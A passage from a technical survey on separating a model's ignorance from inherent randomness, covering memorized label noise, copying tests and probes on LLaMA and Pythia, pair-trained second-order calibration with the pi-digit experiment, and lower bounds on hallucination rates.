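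One could make that comparison without changing the training, by putting a wrong answer in the prompt for flag-0 questions that the network has memorized. If the network copies the wrong answer as readily as it copies answers for new questions, its copying depends only on the flag. If it gives the memorized answer instead, its copying also depends on what it has memorized. The log-loss argument doesn't determine which will happen, since no training prompt gives a wrong answer to a flag-0 question.

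*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) uses a similar design for language models. It tests three models on each question with no supporting text, with correct text, and with misleading text, and samples 15 answers each time. The models can answer some of the questions unaided, so on those questions the misleading text conflicts with stored knowledge.

A more demanding version of the toy task would remove the flag. Suppose half of the questions have fixed answers and half have random ones, and nothing in a question shows which type it is. The network would then have to infer the type from the answers it saw in training. If a question had the same answer all n times, the odds that it is fixed are 2ⁿ⁻¹ to 1, because a random answer would match the first one only half the time on each later occasion. The correct probabilities are:

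| Answers seen in training | Probability that the answer is fixed | Probability of a 1 | After the prompt shows the answer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Some 0s and some 1s | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 five times | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0 five times | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

Without the flag, the first two rows test whether the network can distinguish questions it has never seen from those it has seen with conflicting answers. In both cases it should start at 50%, but an answer in the prompt should change its prediction only if the question is new. The two kinds of question look alike, so to respond correctly, the network must have kept some trace of which ones it has seen with conflicting answers.

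Natural language falls between the two versions. The words "is the largest lake in" indicate that a specific name should follow, much as a flag would, but many sentences have no such cue.

Knowing the type of question is still useful. If a question has exactly one answer and the network spreads its probability over several, the network must lack knowledge, and we can tell this without looking for a separate record of what it has stored. This reasoning doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong, or when a question has several right answers and the network has learned only some of them.

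### Why the noise must be redrawn

A network can memorize a random answer that stays the same throughout training, just as it memorizes the answer to a flag-0 question. Suppose a researcher generates a file in which each flag-1 question appears once, and trains the network on the file ten times. The network is trained on the same answer to each question ten times, so it can lower its training loss on that question from 1 bit to almost zero by memorizing the answer. A researcher who still considered 50% the correct probability for those questions would mistake memorization for overconfidence.

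In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) kept the noise fixed to study how networks memorize it. They trained a four-layer transformer on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had a random wrong answer. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training data might give 7143. In a second task, they trained an eight-layer transformer on two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", again with some wrong answers.

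By step 4,000, the addition network gave the right answer to almost all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen those answers. After step 5,000 it began to produce the wrong labels instead, and by the end of training it had memorized nearly all of them. It still added new numbers correctly, whereas the regression networks with few training tasks lost their general solution as they memorized.

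If the program had drawn new errors each time, the right probability for the correct sum would have been 95% throughout. With fixed errors, 95% is still reasonable for a new sum from the same noisy source, but on the training sums the network does best by being certain of the answers it was given. The learning curves show accuracy, which would be the same whether the network gave the correct answer to a new sum a probability of 95% or 99.9%, so we can't tell from them whether it learned the error rate.

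To see what happens inside the network, Du and colleagues applied its final output step to the activations of earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. It gives a provisional answer for each layer. They looked at the first digit of the answer to memorized wrong sums:

| | One layer before the last | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the correct sum | about 50% | about 0% |
| Matches the memorized wrong answer | about 10% | about 100% |

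The network still computes at least part of the correct sum and then replaces it. In the two-step task, removing the information about the person in the middle (Adam's mentor) from the activations made the network noticeably worse at recalling the wrong answers it had memorized, though it damaged correct reasoning more. A memorized answer does not logically require that information, so memorization seems to build on the ordinary calculation rather than use a separate lookup table.

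Memorizing a wrong answer can change a neuron's response to one sum while leaving its overall pattern of responses to other sums much the same. In one example, the training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. For this sum, the activation of the neuron that mattered most to the memorized answer fell from 2.07 before memorization to 0.18 afterwards. When Du and colleagues restored the earlier activations of whole layers of such neurons, the memorized answers became much weaker and new sums were hardly affected.

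The network's final output thus has high confidence in an answer that conflicts with the one computed in its earlier layers. Looking for such conflicts might reveal memorized noise, but only when a rule, like addition, gives a different answer. The flag task has no rule behind its answers, so a memorized coin toss would look like any other fact. The experiments also used small networks and low noise rates, from 2% to 10%.

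Detecting a conflict in a model's activations does not guarantee that one can predict the model's errors. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave language models arithmetic chains with corrupted steps. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, detected the corruption almost perfectly, but the probes' outputs gave no information about whether the model's final answer was right.

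### The copying test on language models

Ahdritz and colleagues turned the toy result into a test for LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, and for Pythia, another open family. They expected a language model to copy from its prompt more readily when its uncertainty comes from ignorance. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate the procedure with invented probabilities for "Vänern is the largest lake in":

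1. Take the model's most likely next words, here Sweden (40%), Norway (40%) and Europe (20%). This prediction has an entropy of 1.52 bits.
2. Complete the sentence with each word in turn, and put the completed sentence before the original prompt as if it came from a separate document.
3. Compute the new entropy for each. After the hint "Sweden", the prediction might be 90% Sweden and 5% for each of the others, or 0.57 bits. After "Europe" it might barely change.
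4. Use the lowest of these entropies as the score. A low score suggests that the model lacks knowledge, because at least one hint made it nearly certain.

For "Sweden has beautiful", a hint such as "landscapes" should have less effect, since many other words remain possible.

Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model from the same family as a proxy for the truth. They chose words on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits, which is as uncertain as a choice among four to eight equally likely words. They labeled a word "epistemic" if the large model's entropy was close to zero, and "roughly aleatoric" if it was also between 2 and 3 bits. They left out everything in between and used equal numbers of both kinds.

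They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC equals the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen epistemic case ahead of a randomly chosen aleatoric one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The baseline uses only the small model's original entropy.

| Small model | Large model | Baseline AUC | Copying test AUC |
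|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 65B | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 12B | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Pythia 1B | Pythia 12B | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The names give the number of weights, in millions or billions. An AUC of 0.71 means the test ranks about 7 in 10 pairs correctly. This is clearly better than chance, but far from the clean separation in the toy task.

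The method needs the marker between documents. In a separate comparison on LLaMA 7B and 30B, removing it lowered the AUC from 0.68 to 0.56. Ahdritz and colleagues reason that a hint from another document imitates further training. If reading more documents would resolve the uncertainty, one more document in the prompt should help too. Within a single document, a phrase that has occurred once is likely to recur word for word even if the author could have chosen different words, so copying it reveals little.

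In another comparison, the hints were ten random tokens instead of the model's own candidates, and the AUC was still 0.61. This suggests that part of the score comes from something other than the model accepting a plausible answer, perhaps a general tendency to repeat text after certain prompts.

Pythia models tended to repeat the hint whatever the prompt. Ahdritz and colleagues did not find a definite cause, but they suspect it matters that Pythia's training data marked only the ends of documents, while LLaMA has separate markers for beginnings and ends. Pythia models may still be able to tell the types of uncertainty apart, because a model with that ability could copy everything anyway if its training taught it to continue repetitions.

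### Probes for a larger model's confidence

The second method suggests that Pythia does represent something like this. Ahdritz and colleagues trained linear probes on the small model's activations to predict the same labels. They trained the probes only on Wikipedia articles written after the LLaMA models' training data ended, but also tested them on other kinds of text.

| Test text | AUC, LLaMA 7B with 30B | AUC, Pythia 1.4B with 12B |
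|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Code | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| European Parliament proceedings | 0.79 | 0.76 |

On Wikipedia, a threshold on the small model's entropy reached only 0.54 for LLaMA and 0.59 for Pythia, so the activations contain much more information about the larger model's confidence than the entropy does.

These results are for equal numbers of clear cases of each kind. When the researchers included intermediate cases, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from the high 80s to about 75%. On data with the natural proportions, where the large model is rarely confident about these words, one nonlinear probe was right in 70% of the cases it flagged but found only 14% of the cases it should have flagged, which Ahdritz and colleagues consider too low for practical use.

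As in the toy task, it is unclear what the probes detect. The words on which the larger model was much more confident were often names, dates and technical terms, so a probe could do well by recognizing that a specific fact comes next, much like reading the flag in the toy task. The researchers balanced the data so that the preceding token alone could not reveal the label, and the probes' success on code shows that they did not rely only on peculiarities of Wikipedia. But neither check rules out a general representation of "a specific fact belongs here". Since the small model was uncertain about all the selected words, such a representation would often be enough to identify ignorance, even if the model did not keep track of what it had learned.

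### The trouble with using a larger model as the truth

When a question has an answer that neither model knows, it is wrongly labeled "aleatoric". This seems to have happened in one of the examples that Ahdritz and colleagues list as failures of the copying test. The prompt ends just after Anastas Ngjela's birth date, apparently at the start of his date of death. LLaMA 30B was uncertain, so the label was "aleatoric", while the copying test indicated ignorance. The test was probably correct, because a date of death has one right answer. If such cases are common, the reported AUC understates how well the test works.

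Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that a larger reference model would solve this problem. It would help with facts that the small model failed to learn, but not with facts missing from the training data, because models in one family share that data.

The reference model can also be too confident. If it has memorized a passage, the writer's free choices look like knowable facts. Using recent articles reduces this risk. Larger models also recognize subtler regularities, such as obscure idioms, so one model can predict a continuation that another can't. The boundary between the two labels therefore depends on which large model the researchers use.

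They also tried a method that didn't need a larger model. They used Wikidata, a database of facts, to build prompts with one right answer, such as "Stockholm is located in", and reversed prompts with at least five, such as "Sweden is home to". They could not produce a varied enough set, and the models did not respond to the prompts as intended.

### When several answers are right

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of this kind, in which many questions have several right answers, and proved why such a dataset is needed. They define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence KL(p* ‖ p) between the true distribution of answers p* and the model's prediction p. If a question has only one right answer, this equals −log p(right answer), so a widely spread prediction must have a large error.

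Without that assumption, the prediction alone is not enough to determine the error. For any prediction over K answers, the error is zero under one true distribution and at least log K under another. In the flag task, the simplest case, there are two answers, and a prediction of 50% has zero error if the answer is random and an error of log 2, or 1 bit, if it is fixed.

Disagreement between several trained networks can mislead in the same way. Suppose one network assigns 100% probability to 0 and another assigns 100% to 1. They disagree as much as possible, but if the answer is a coin toss, the average of their predictions is exactly right.

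To test this on language models, Tomov and colleagues estimated the true distribution from how often questions and answers occur together in text. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, they counted 188 occurrences for Elsa and 91 for Anna, so a model should answer Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. On such questions, existing methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty did little better than chance. Researchers had tested these methods almost entirely on questions with one answer. However, frequency in text is a debatable standard of truth, because a model that always said Elsa would be counted as having a large error even though its answer would always be correct.

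The proof covers only methods that look at a single prediction, so it does not rule out the copying test. The copying test separates the two kinds of question in the toy task by comparing predictions for different prompts.

To find out what type of question a model faces, *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates ambiguity from the question's possible interpretations, without asking the model to answer. Many other methods rephrase or clarify an ambiguous question and measure how much the model's answers vary, but according to the paper, the answers also reflect what the model doesn't know. For "Who won the championship in 2024?", one can list the championships it might refer to without knowing who won any of them. This would supply something like the missing flag and allow the model's knowledge to be assessed separately.

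### Confident errors and signals inside the model

The copying test and the probes cover only words about which the small model is visibly uncertain, so they miss confident errors. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) tested small language models in 35 model-dataset combinations. In 32 of them, the average entropy per token was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. A method that first selects tokens with 2 to 3 bits of entropy would find almost none.

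Comparing different models can reveal some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) examined the 5% of cases in which a model's own answers varied least and found significantly more disagreement with other models when the answer was wrong. Like using a larger reference model, this comparison can't expose an error that all the models share.

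The evidence that models contain a separate signal for ignorance is mixed. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (Kim, Yoo and Oh, 2025) used a refined version of the logit lens to read five language models' provisional predictions at each layer as they answered multiple-choice questions. The leading answer's probability rose abruptly at about the same layers for right and wrong answers, though it ended lower for wrong ones. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later, but the correlation was weak. This suggests that the models don't process questions differently when they lack the answer. It does not contradict the probe results, since a model can represent its uncertainty without changing how it computes the answer.

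*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found little evidence that Gemma 3 27B, a language model from Google, has information about its errors beyond its ordinary confidence. Linear probes explained 58% of the variance in a calibrated measure of the model's confidence, but they distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUC of only 0.59, no better than the confidence measure itself at 0.62. The probes also revealed no further information about correctness that helped predict when the model would decline to answer.

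*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to check whether artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty. Researchers make a model artificially uncertain, train a probe to detect that uncertainty from the model's activations, and then test whether the probe also detects real uncertainty in the original model. A probe trained on the flag task would probably fail this test, because it could learn to detect the flag, which real questions don't have.

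## Statements about the digits of pi: training on pairs of answers to expose ignorance

In the flag task, a label marks which questions have random answers. Johnson and colleagues do without such a label by training a network on two independent answers to every question and measuring how much the first answer changes the network's prediction of the second. Their main test of this method on text uses true statements about the digits of pi.

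### Second-order calibration

A calibrated network may give one average prediction for a group of inputs that it cannot tell apart. The average is 50% for a group of fair coins, and also for a group in which half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half land heads 10% of the time.

Second-order calibration requires the network to report the variance of the true probabilities within the group as well as their average. The variance is 0 for the fair coins and 0.16 for the mixed group, where every coin is 0.4 away from the average. (The full definition also covers how the probabilities of different answers vary together.)

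Training data normally contain one outcome per input and never the true probability. If each coin is flipped only once, half the flips land heads in both groups, so the data can't be used to tell the groups apart. Flipping each coin twice reveals the difference, because the two flips agree 50% of the time in the first group and 82% of the time in the second.

### Two answers to each question

Each training example consists of a question and two answers, drawn independently from the same source. The network predicts the first answer from the question alone, then the second from the question and the first answer. Training uses the ordinary log loss.

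Johnson and colleagues call using the first answer "cheating", like a student looking at a neighbour's paper, which would not help an expert. The copying test in the previous section also shows a model an answer, but it depends on whatever copying habits the model learned from ordinary text. Here the log loss rewards the network for using the first answer exactly as much as doing so helps it predict the second.

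Let p(y) be the predicted probability that the first answer is y, and p(y|y) the probability that the second answer is y when the first was y. The estimated variance and the confidence ratio are

V = p(y) × [p(y|y) − p(y)] and C = p(y)/p(y|y).

After training, one answer is enough to compute both. One scores it as a first answer, then scores it again as a second answer that follows itself. For coins landing heads, a perfect pair predictor would give:

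| Coins the network cannot tell apart | p(y) | p(y\|y) | V | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fair | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Every bias equally likely | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
| Half land heads 90% of the time, half 10% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Half have two heads, half two tails | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the second row, one head raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, so V is 1/2 × (2/3 − 1/2) = 1/12. This is the variance of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

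The agreement is not a coincidence. Write P for the true probability of y, which varies from input to input within a group. The two answers are independent once the input is fixed, so both are y with probability P². A network that is calibrated on pairs must then satisfy

p(y) = average of P, and p(y) × p(y|y) = average of P².

V, the variance of P, is the second quantity minus the square of the first. Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that every second-order calibrated predictor corresponds to exactly one calibrated predictor of pairs. Researchers can therefore apply the usual methods for improving calibration to pairs without new theory.

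### A limit on false answers

V limits how far the prediction is likely to be from the truth. By Chebyshev's inequality, P differs from p(y) by √(V/β) or more for at most a fraction β of the inputs. For example, if V is 0.0005, at least 95% of the inputs have a true probability within 0.1 of the prediction.

For text, where any particular sentence has a low probability, a more useful question is whether the source could have produced the answer at all. Johnson and colleagues call an answer with P = 0 a "statistical hallucination" and prove that its probability is at most 1 − C. One way to see this is through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives

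(average of P)² ≤ (average of P²) × (share of inputs with P > 0).

Dividing by the average of P² gives C on the left, so the answer is possible for at least a fraction C of inputs. A system that answers only when C is above 0.95 would give impossible answers at most 5% of the time, if it is calibrated on pairs and selects its answers using only the network's outputs.

The bound can be loose. With uniformly distributed biases, C is 0.75, so heads can be impossible for at most a quarter of the coins, but it is actually impossible for none. If instead a quarter of the coins had two tails and the rest landed heads two thirds of the time, p(y) and p(y|y) would be unchanged and the bound would be exact. In general, the bound is exact when all nonzero values of P are equal.

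### The pi experiment

The digits of pi come close to this exact case. Every request has the form "Tell me about digit 24 of π". A program looks up the digit and writes two true replies, choosing the content and wording at random. If the digit is 6, the replies might be "That's an even number" and "It is spelled S I X". One reply in a hundred is "Reply hazy, try again", which counts as true for every digit.

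Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 19 million weights for 50,000 steps of 1,024 examples each. The program that generated the examples chose early digits much more often than late ones. Its sampling rule implies that about 9,000 examples were about digit 236, but only about 24 were about digit 2506. After training, the researchers sampled 120 replies from the model for each of the first 3,000 digits and checked whether the program could have generated them.

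For a digit about which the network has learned nothing, C should equal the share of the ten possible digits that make the reply true. "That's an even number" is true for half of them, and reading it once doubles the chance that it is true. The choice of wording stays as unpredictable as before, so it affects p(y) and p(y|y) equally and cancels out. For digit 2506, the network gave these ratios:

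| Reply | Share of digits for which it is true | C |
|---|---|---|
| That's an even number | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| That is spelled with 5 letters | 0.3 | 0.28 |
| That's spelled S E V E N | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| It is spelled T H R E E | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| That's the number six | 0.1 | 0.29 |

Four of the five ratios are close to the values for complete ignorance. The ratio for six is too high, but another reply naming six had a similar ratio of 0.25, so the network may have assigned six a higher probability than the other digits. The network had learned digit 236, which is an 8, and correct replies for that digit had ratios between 0.93 and 1.2.

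Among all sampled replies with C below 1, the share that were false was generally slightly lower than 1 − C, as the bound predicts.

A system can avoid some false replies by withholding replies with low scores. Johnson and colleagues compared C with three other scores: the reply's total log-probability, its average log-probability per token, and the number of other samples with the same meaning. For a given number of replies kept, filtering by C left a similar or lower share of false ones.

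Log-probability does worse because it penalizes unusual wording. The program begins a reply with "That's" about eleven times as often as with "Sure, it is", whether or not the reply is true. Counting samples with the same meaning avoids this problem, but it required a table of equivalent sentences and either 10 or 120 samples per group. It also does not count agreement between different statements, such as "It's 6" and "It's spelled S I X".

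The comparison favours C in one respect. In the pi task, a statement has the same probability for every digit that makes it true, so nearly all the network's uncertainty about P comes from not knowing whether the statement is true. With real text, a network may also be unsure how people usually phrase the answer to a question, which would lower C and make a true answer look doubtful.

### Ratios above 1

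A network calibrated on pairs cannot give a C above 1, because a variance cannot be negative. Johnson and colleagues were surprised to find ratios above 1, including a few of about 10,000 or more.

For digit 236, for example, the network sampled the reply "Sure, that is spelled with 8 letters", although no digit has a name of eight letters. The network gave this reply a probability of about 1 in 8,000 as a first answer, but only about 1 in 115 million as a second answer following the same reply, so C was about 15,000. Its second prediction mostly corrected the mistake instead of repeating it.

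Replies with ratios between 1 and 2 were usually correct, while most of those with extremely large ratios were false or malformed. A filter that kept the highest ratios would therefore select some of the worst replies. Johnson and colleagues instead ranked replies by how far C was from 1 in either direction, and this version did well in the comparison. The theory does not justify this particular correction, because it assumes that the problem cannot occur.

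For yes-or-no outcomes, pairs also provide a guarantee that does not require a calibrated network. Suppose the network predicts a probability q, and the two outcomes y₁ and y₂ are each 0 or 1. The expected value of

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

is (P − q)², the squared error of the prediction. If q is 0.5 and P is 0.9, the product is 0.25 when the outcomes agree and −0.25 when they differ. They agree 82% of the time, so the average is 0.16, or 0.4². With enough held-out pairs, one can thus measure a network's average error without ever knowing a true probability, and widen its intervals if they are too narrow.

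Barber had proved in 2020 that, without assumptions about the source, any valid interval for P based on only one outcome per input must usually include 0 or 1, even if P is near 50%. The guarantee from pairs holds only on average over random inputs, so, like average coverage, it can hide errors on particular kinds of input.

### What the two answers have in common

Another experiment shows how the choice of pairs determines what counts as ignorance. Johnson and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million weights to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake to reach a goal. One of the lake's nine squares is unsafe, and the experts always know which. The transformer receives this information in only half of the examples.

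Ordinary imitation would be dangerous when the unsafe square's location is hidden. Every expert path in the training data is safe, and many cross the lake, so the network would learn to cross it at random. With paired training, both paths in an example come from experts avoiding the same unsafe square. The network can infer something about where that square is from the first path, so it gives a path across the lake a higher probability after seeing it once, which makes that path's C low. Accepting only paths with C within 0.05 of 1 left only the routes around the lake. When the location was visible, the same rule allowed crossings, though it sometimes rejected safe ones.

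If the unsafe square had changed between the two paths, the first path would have given no information about the second, and the network would have treated the location as chance. So whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on what the two answers share, which a researcher controls by choosing how to collect them. This gives a practical way to decide what counts as knowable, the question raised by the coin toss with a known physical state.

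### Why ensembles and Gaussian processes can be confidently wrong

The more common methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty use one outcome per input and make up for the missing information with assumptions. Johnson and colleagues tested these methods on a problem with a single input x and a yes-or-no outcome. The probability of "yes" rises and falls very quickly near x = 0 and more slowly elsewhere. The training data had two outcomes for each of 25,000 inputs, and these methods treated each outcome as a separate example.

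An ensemble of eight networks failed to learn the fast oscillation. All eight smoothed it out in a similar way, so their predictions were close together and the ensemble's estimated uncertainty was low where its predictions were far off. If the true probability alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 and every network outputs 0.5, the disagreement between them is zero, but the squared error is 0.16.

A Gaussian process classifier did no better. Its kernel assumed that the probability changes more slowly near zero than it does, and with so much data the classifier gave a wrong curve with high confidence. The memorizing predictor in regression fails in the same way when the true slope is not on its list.

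The pair-trained network also failed to fit the oscillation, but the variance it estimated was close to its actual squared error. A third standard method, evidential deep learning, trains a network to output a distribution over probabilities. It gave high uncertainty estimates in places where it fitted well.

Johnson and colleagues chose the Gaussian process's kernel to make the failure clear, and a standard measure of fit preferred a kernel that allows faster changes. Someone who tried several kernels might have noticed the problem, although the reported variance did not reveal it. Pair training can also fail, because it measures error only on inputs like those in training. The pair-trained network was overconfident too beyond about x = 3, where there was little data.

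### A test on ambiguous images

The method can be tested on real data with CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. At least 50 people labelled each image, and their answers give an estimate of the true probabilities. Johnson and colleagues first trained on a related set of 50,000 images with three labels each, then trained on half of CIFAR-10H and tested on the other half. At each training step, the pair-trained network saw two randomly chosen labels per image.

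They also made the task harder by splitting every class into three random subclasses (dog became dog-1, dog-2 and dog-3), which adds chance. Scrambling the central pixels in the same way in every image adds ignorance, because the images lose no information but become harder to learn. The table compares each method's reported variance with its actual squared error, summed over classes.

| Images | Pair-trained: reported | Actual | Ensemble: reported | Actual |
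|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.014 | 0.053 |
| Extra subclasses | 0.032 | 0.028 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| Scrambled | 0.280 | 0.286 | 0.028 | 0.289 |
| Both changes | 0.153 | 0.150 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

(The subclasses reduce the squared error because they divide each error among three smaller probabilities.)

The two methods made equally large errors, and both were 94.9% accurate on the original images. But the ensemble underestimated its error by a factor of about four on the original images and about ten on the scrambled ones. Its variance was 0.014 on both the easiest and hardest versions of the full task, though its error was nearly three times as large on the hardest. Its ordinary calibration was also similar on the two, so neither variance nor calibration would have shown how much worse it had become.

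These results are for the better of two pair-trained networks, whose design makes it more sensitive to differences between inputs. The plainer network somewhat underestimated its error on the original images, with an estimate of 0.052 against an actual error of 0.068. With so little data, pair-trained networks also sometimes produced negative variances, which Johnson and colleagues discouraged with a training penalty.

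### More than two answers

Pairs reveal the average and variance of the true probabilities but not the rest of their distribution. For example, suppose two thirds of the coins in a batch are fair, one sixth have two heads and one sixth have two tails. The probability of heads has an average of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12, just as if it were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so V and C are the same in both cases. Yet heads is impossible for a sixth of the coins in this batch, and their average entropy is 0.67 bits instead of 0.72. Sets of three flips don't distinguish the two cases either, but sets of four do, because all four flips land heads 20.8% of the time for this batch and 20% for the uniform distribution.

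Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extended the method to any number k of independent answers. Their higher-order calibration requires a predictor to report the whole distribution of true probabilities within each group. The entropy split from the first section then gives the correct average amount of chance in the group, whatever the source of the data. With k answers, one can recover the averages of P, P² and so on up to Pᵏ, and the remaining error in the distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k.

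Two answers are enough if one measures chance by 4P(1 − P) instead of entropy, because this formula contains no power of P higher than P². Its average is 0.67 for both sets of coins above.

On CIFAR-10H, Ahdritz and colleagues started with an ordinary network trained on one label per image. They sorted images into 100 bins by the predicted class and its probability, then used half of the images to record how sets of k labels were distributed in each bin. On the other half, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty improved as k grew, and using more than two labels clearly helped. The network doesn't need retraining, but every image in a bin gets the same estimate.

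The amount of data needed for the guarantee grows with the number of possible combinations of k labels, which rises quickly with k. With ten classes, there are 55 combinations of two labels and 92,378 of ten. When the answers are whole sentences, even pairs are too numerous to tabulate, so the pi experiment had to rely on a transformer to generalize across them.

*Can we trust our models?* (2026) uses a similar name, "epistemic calibration", for a different condition on predictors that output a distribution over probabilities. Among all inputs that receive the same distribution, the frequency of the outcome must equal that distribution's mean. One outcome per input is enough to check this, but the condition does not test whether the distribution's spread is correct. For example, a predictor would satisfy it by describing every fair coin as equally likely to have two heads or two tails.

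### The shortage of second answers

The method isn't limited to small networks, but it needs two answers to the same input, which ordinary text rarely provides. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends pair training to regression, notes that the vast majority of datasets have one answer per input. It proves that a model trained to predict pairs from such data can estimate only the total uncertainty. If each answer is simply repeated to make a pair, the second always matches the first, so p(y|y) is 1 and the pairs are the same for a fair coin as for a choice between two trick coins.

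Simulated data are an exception, because a program can always generate a second outcome. In the regression example with one observed point, two independent outputs at x = 3 have a covariance of 1.8, which is the epistemic part of the total variance of 2.05. Networks like TabPFN, which train on simulated tables, could in principle learn to separate the epistemic part from the noise by training on such pairs.

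For real data, second answers usually have to come from people. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) uses the opinions of several experts to train an ensemble that estimates aleatoric uncertainty. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement within a second ensemble, which could miss errors that all its members share. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that its estimates of aleatoric uncertainty matched human disagreement only on datasets that recorded such disagreement. Some outcomes can't be observed twice, and Ahdritz and colleagues note that a patient has only one medical outcome.

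Internet text contains repeated answers to some questions, but they are seldom independent. If one website copies another, the second answer follows the first even where an independent writer would have chosen different words, so a free choice of wording looks like ignorance. If people on a forum avoid repeating each other, p(y|y) falls, and the model looks less ignorant than it is.

Independent answers would not guarantee truth either. In the pi task, the source makes only true statements, so a statement is false exactly when the source could not make it. But human writers sometimes repeat misconceptions, and a model that repeated a common misconception exactly as often as people do would have a C of 1.

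Johnson and colleagues suggest collecting paired answers for fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, which uses little enough data for people to write. Ahdritz and colleagues mention that a large model used to train a smaller one can also supply as many independent answers as needed. The smaller model would then learn where it differs from the larger one, but would treat the larger model's ignorance as chance.

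## Invented biographies and knowledge graphs: uncertainty about stored facts

A language model that gives a wrong birthday may never have seen the right date, may have seen it without learning it, or may have learned a wrong date from its training data. In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) distinguish these three cases and point out that nobody can tell them apart with ordinary training data, because nobody knows exactly what the data contain. If the facts are invented or come from a database, researchers can count how often the model saw each one.

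Suppose a person's birthday never occurred in training. The best prediction gives each day of the year a probability of about 1/365. Its entropy is 8.5 bits, all of it epistemic, since the person has only one birthday. A language model writes by sampling from its predictions, so if it begins a sentence about this person's birthday, it will give a wrong date about 364 times out of 365. A calibrated model can therefore still make false statements, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) calculates how often this has to happen.

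### A minimum rate of false statements

Their argument is about arbitrary facts, which no rule connects to other facts, such as what a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday. It doesn't cover inequalities like 572 < 120523, because a model can learn the rule behind them.

A calibrated model should state new facts, meaning those absent from its training data, about as often as real text does. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, approximates this rate using the facts that occur once in the training data.

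Suppose 200 of 1,000 training statements each state a fact that occurs nowhere else in the data. If one of the 1,000 is removed at random, the probability that its fact is missing from the other 999 is 200/1,000, or 0.2. A new statement from the same source is in almost the same position relative to the full 1,000, so the probability that it states an unseen fact is about 0.2. The monofact rate, which is 0.2 here, is the number of facts that occur exactly once divided by the number of training statements.

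A fact with probability p is missing from n independent statements with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected total probability of unseen facts is therefore Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ, summed over all facts, while the expected monofact rate is Σ p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The two are nearly equal when n is large, whatever the probabilities of the individual facts.

In the example, a calibrated model gives about 0.2 of its probability to statements it has never seen. It can't tell which of them are true, and false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 0.2 goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

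rate of false statements ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e⁻ˢ/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n),

where there are at least eˢ possible false statements for every true one. To measure miscalibration, they group statements to which the model gives similar probabilities, and compare the model's probability for each statement with the average true probability in its group.

The last term matters for small datasets. With 1,000 statements and δ = 0.05 it is 0.17, so a monofact rate of 0.2 gives a lower bound of only 0.03. With a million statements the term shrinks to 0.005.

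The proof rests on four assumptions:

- Each document states at most one fact.
- All training statements are true, and they are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
- There are far more possible false statements than true ones.
- Given the training data, all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. (A weaker version allows limited differences.)

Kalai and Vempala chose clean training data to show that false statements arise even under ideal conditions. But they acknowledge that the messiness of real text could also lower the minimum, for instance if it helps the model to see several facts in one document. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because real facts come with clues. For example, if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can easily guess the lunches it hasn't seen.

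Birthdays strain the third assumption. There are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so at 99% confidence the term 3e⁻ˢ/δ is 300/364, or 0.82, and the bound is almost useless. Kalai and colleagues later found an argument that suits birthdays better. They turn the language model into a classifier that has to recognize valid statements, and test it on an equal mixture of true statements and random false ones. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a higher probability than 1 divided by the number of possible false statements. They prove that

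rate of false statements ≥ 2 × classification error − (true statements/false statements) − miscalibration,

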